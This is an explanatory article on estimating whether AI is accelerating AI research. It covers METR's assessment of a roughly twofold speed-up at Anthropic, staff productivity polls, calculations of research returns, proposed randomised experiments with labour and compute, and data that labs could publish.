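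This measures the make-up of research effort, but not the amount of effort or r. The share could have risen because models improved, because staff moved to projects that suit agents, or because agents leave a fuller written record than people do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard way to measure this, and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risk.

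Hours worked come closer to measuring effort. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic overtook people in total hours worked in March 2026, and by August the agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. But these agents spend about 80% of each session waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes that waiting, they actively work about 1.2 hours for every human hour.

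OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for internal coding is also a measure of effort. The rise is hard to interpret without the starting level, because going from 0.01% to 1% would matter far less than going from 0.5% to 50%. Part of it could come from longer reasoning on each task or from agents running with little supervision. Most of this compute is so recent that its results have not yet appeared in any measure of efficiency, so adding it to the effort count would immediately lower the estimated r, as in the false alarm.

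None of these increases necessarily means that progress is faster. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it, Anthropic's threshold for faster progress requires that overall capabilities be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI be the plausible cause. In August, when the automation index reached 26%, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had met this threshold. AI could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace of progress if that quarter was not what limited progress.

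### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Anthropic then gave METR access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks, ending on 29 October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the main results. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR estimated that the speed-up was between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed about 80% of it to AI.

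Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR considered several other explanations for the speed-up and ruled out growing compute. A wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If METR chose October 2025 because the chart bends there, an uncertainty interval that ignores how the date was chosen is too narrow.

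Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to interpret much of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He defended the redactions by saying the details could help other companies go faster, and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

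Assessments differ on when Anthropic reached its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reads the results as showing that Anthropic has now crossed it. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

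A doubled pace would be consistent with an r above or below one, because a large rise in effort speeds up progress in either case. According to Rodriguez, the chart became about twice as steep around October 2025, which is a step up to a faster pace. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising after compute and staff stopped growing, but both are still growing. Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) is that METR has observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far. That is relevant to the view that agents soon run out of easy improvements, but Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, so people were choosing much of the work.

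Cotra estimates the rise in effort behind the doubled pace:

1. Capabilities depend on software and training compute. If compute grows as before and overall progress doubles, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers' labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
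3. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months at the new pace, the gain in labour may have to be around 10-fold.

The tenfold figure is similar to results from informal staff polls at Anthropic, in which some employees put their own speed-up at up to 12 times. But the tenfold figure can't be used to estimate r, because Cotra derived it by assuming how output responds to labour. A forecaster needs a separate measure of effort, and the polls are nearly the only one available.

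Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in March and up to 12-fold in October, a threefold rise in seven months. For a rough estimate, take those reports at face value and suppose that staff also grew 2.4-fold a year, chips grew 3.3-fold a year, and labour and chips have equal weights. The logarithm of research effort then grew by about 1.97 a year. If software progress, also in logarithms, rose from 1.10 a year to between 2.5 and 3 times that, r would be 1.4 to 1.7, and the part available to labour alone would be 0.7 to 0.8. If the true productivity gain grew only half as fast as staff reported, the part available to labour would be 0.9 to 1.1, so the forecast could depend on how much employees overstate their gains in a Slack poll.

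### Whether each index point adds enough

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question from the other direction and ask how much better AI has to make research for an acceleration to sustain itself. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed one:

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The index rises 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They set r at one, so their threshold is a gain of 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point. They inferred a gain of about 9% from the fourfold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported.

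The calibration takes its r from human-era data, so it assumes that returns hold once AI does the research. If r were 1.4, the requirement would be 11% per point. If a forecaster updated r to 0.55 during a false alarm, the requirement would rise to 28%, and a lab close to acceleration would look far from it.

The 9% figure is no more reliable. It comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than the median answer. The figure also relies on a 16-point index gap that ends at a different model, Opus 4.8. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and framing, and the difficulty of giving calibrated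 answers to such questions.

An average since early 2025 could also hide a recent rise. If the gain tripled between March and October, as the polls suggest, and models gained nine points in that time (the pace of the Epoch index since 2024), each point made staff about 13% more productive. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast, the figure would be about 6%. In both cases, research effort would rise by less than staff productivity, since labour is only part of it. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft.

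### Varying labour and compute on purpose

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and would now learn more from experiments. They suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how many software improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs randomise both labour and experiment compute across teams.

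Four groups of teams would be enough to start with: one with normal resources, one with more labour, one with more compute and one with more of both. If doubling both makes progress 1.52 times as fast, λ is 0.6. The groups given more of only one input would show whether thinking can replace experiments. The table gives the expected pace when only labour rises, with λ at 0.6 and equal starting weights.

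| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| 2.58 | 1.26 | 2.50 |

Doubling labour would barely distinguish the last three rows, though they imply very different futures. A tenfold increase would separate them and require far fewer teams. If progress typically varies by a factor of about 1.6 between similar teams, detecting a 1.23-fold effect 80% of the time takes about 90 teams in each group, while detecting a twofold effect takes about nine.

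No lab has hundreds of spare human teams or wants to make some of them ten times as large. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, which is cheaper and is the kind the forecasts are about. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, although their answers would have the usual weaknesses of surveys. Cunningham and colleagues would like to replace the 9% figure with the result of a randomised trial that measures how much extra capability adds to productivity, for example by giving some researchers a newer model than others.

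Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate. Testing whether small-scale improvements work at the largest scale requires a training run at that scale, which few organisations can afford. A lab can also learn little about β from short trials, because too few improvements accumulate in them. To estimate it, the lab would have to follow its teams for a long time or start them from several stages of the same program.

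### Return curves and company records

Repeating METR's spending curves from the NanoGPT speedrun with each new model would show whether the point where agents level off keeps rising. Each repeat would need the same task, starting program and range of budgets, and the solutions would have to stay out of training data. Cunningham and colleagues ask for such curves on real training problems, for people, agents and mixed teams.

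The task must also leave room for improvement. In one safety experiment, Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, although the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. With only 3% of the gap left, this task can hardly show whether a later model has higher returns.

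Companies could supply much of what r needs without running any experiment. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would update the growth of algorithmic efficiency;
- research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, year by year, with an index of input prices;
- staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers;
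- efficiency measured at several scales of training;
- the share of technical advances that AI produced.

The price index matters because the growth rate of effort is the growth rate of spending minus that of prices. If spending triples in a year while prices fall by 20%, the logarithm of effort rises by 1.32, compared with 1.10 if prices had stayed constant. If efficiency also triples, r would be 0.83, compared with 1 if the fall in prices were ignored.

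*When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that without such data it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. It notes that nearly all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic's redactions suggest that even a company willing to share data will withhold some of the most useful figures, so outside reviewers may have to estimate r from private data and publish only the result.

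### Results that would count against each view

The four views predict different things about measurements that a lab could make.

| View | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The estimates carry over | The number of AI copies that match one engineer changes as a program becomes harder to improve |
| The estimates are too low | Models that surpass the best researchers get no more progress from the same experiments than earlier models did |
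| The estimates are too high | Agents working alone keep finding improvements as cheaply as people do, at large budgets and on programs that people have already improved for years |
| The estimates are not structural | λ and β stay the same as AI's share of the research rises from almost nothing to most of it |

The test of the carry-over view follows from combining all research effort into one quantity, which requires that number of copies to stay fixed.

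The comparison has to hold compute fixed to test the view that quality makes the estimates too low. Otherwise, a better model might succeed because it ran more experiments. To test the view that agents exhaust the easy improvements, the comparison has to exclude human help. The doubled pace at Anthropic involved human help, so it doesn't refute that view.

The view that the estimates are not structural is the hardest to test. Teams inside one company already differ in how much of their work AI leads, so a lab could estimate λ for each team and compare the values. But finding no difference would not be enough to reject this view, since Rudebusch's test missed most of the breaks he had built into his data. The estimates would have to be precise enough to rule out even a shift of about 10%, which could change the forecast.
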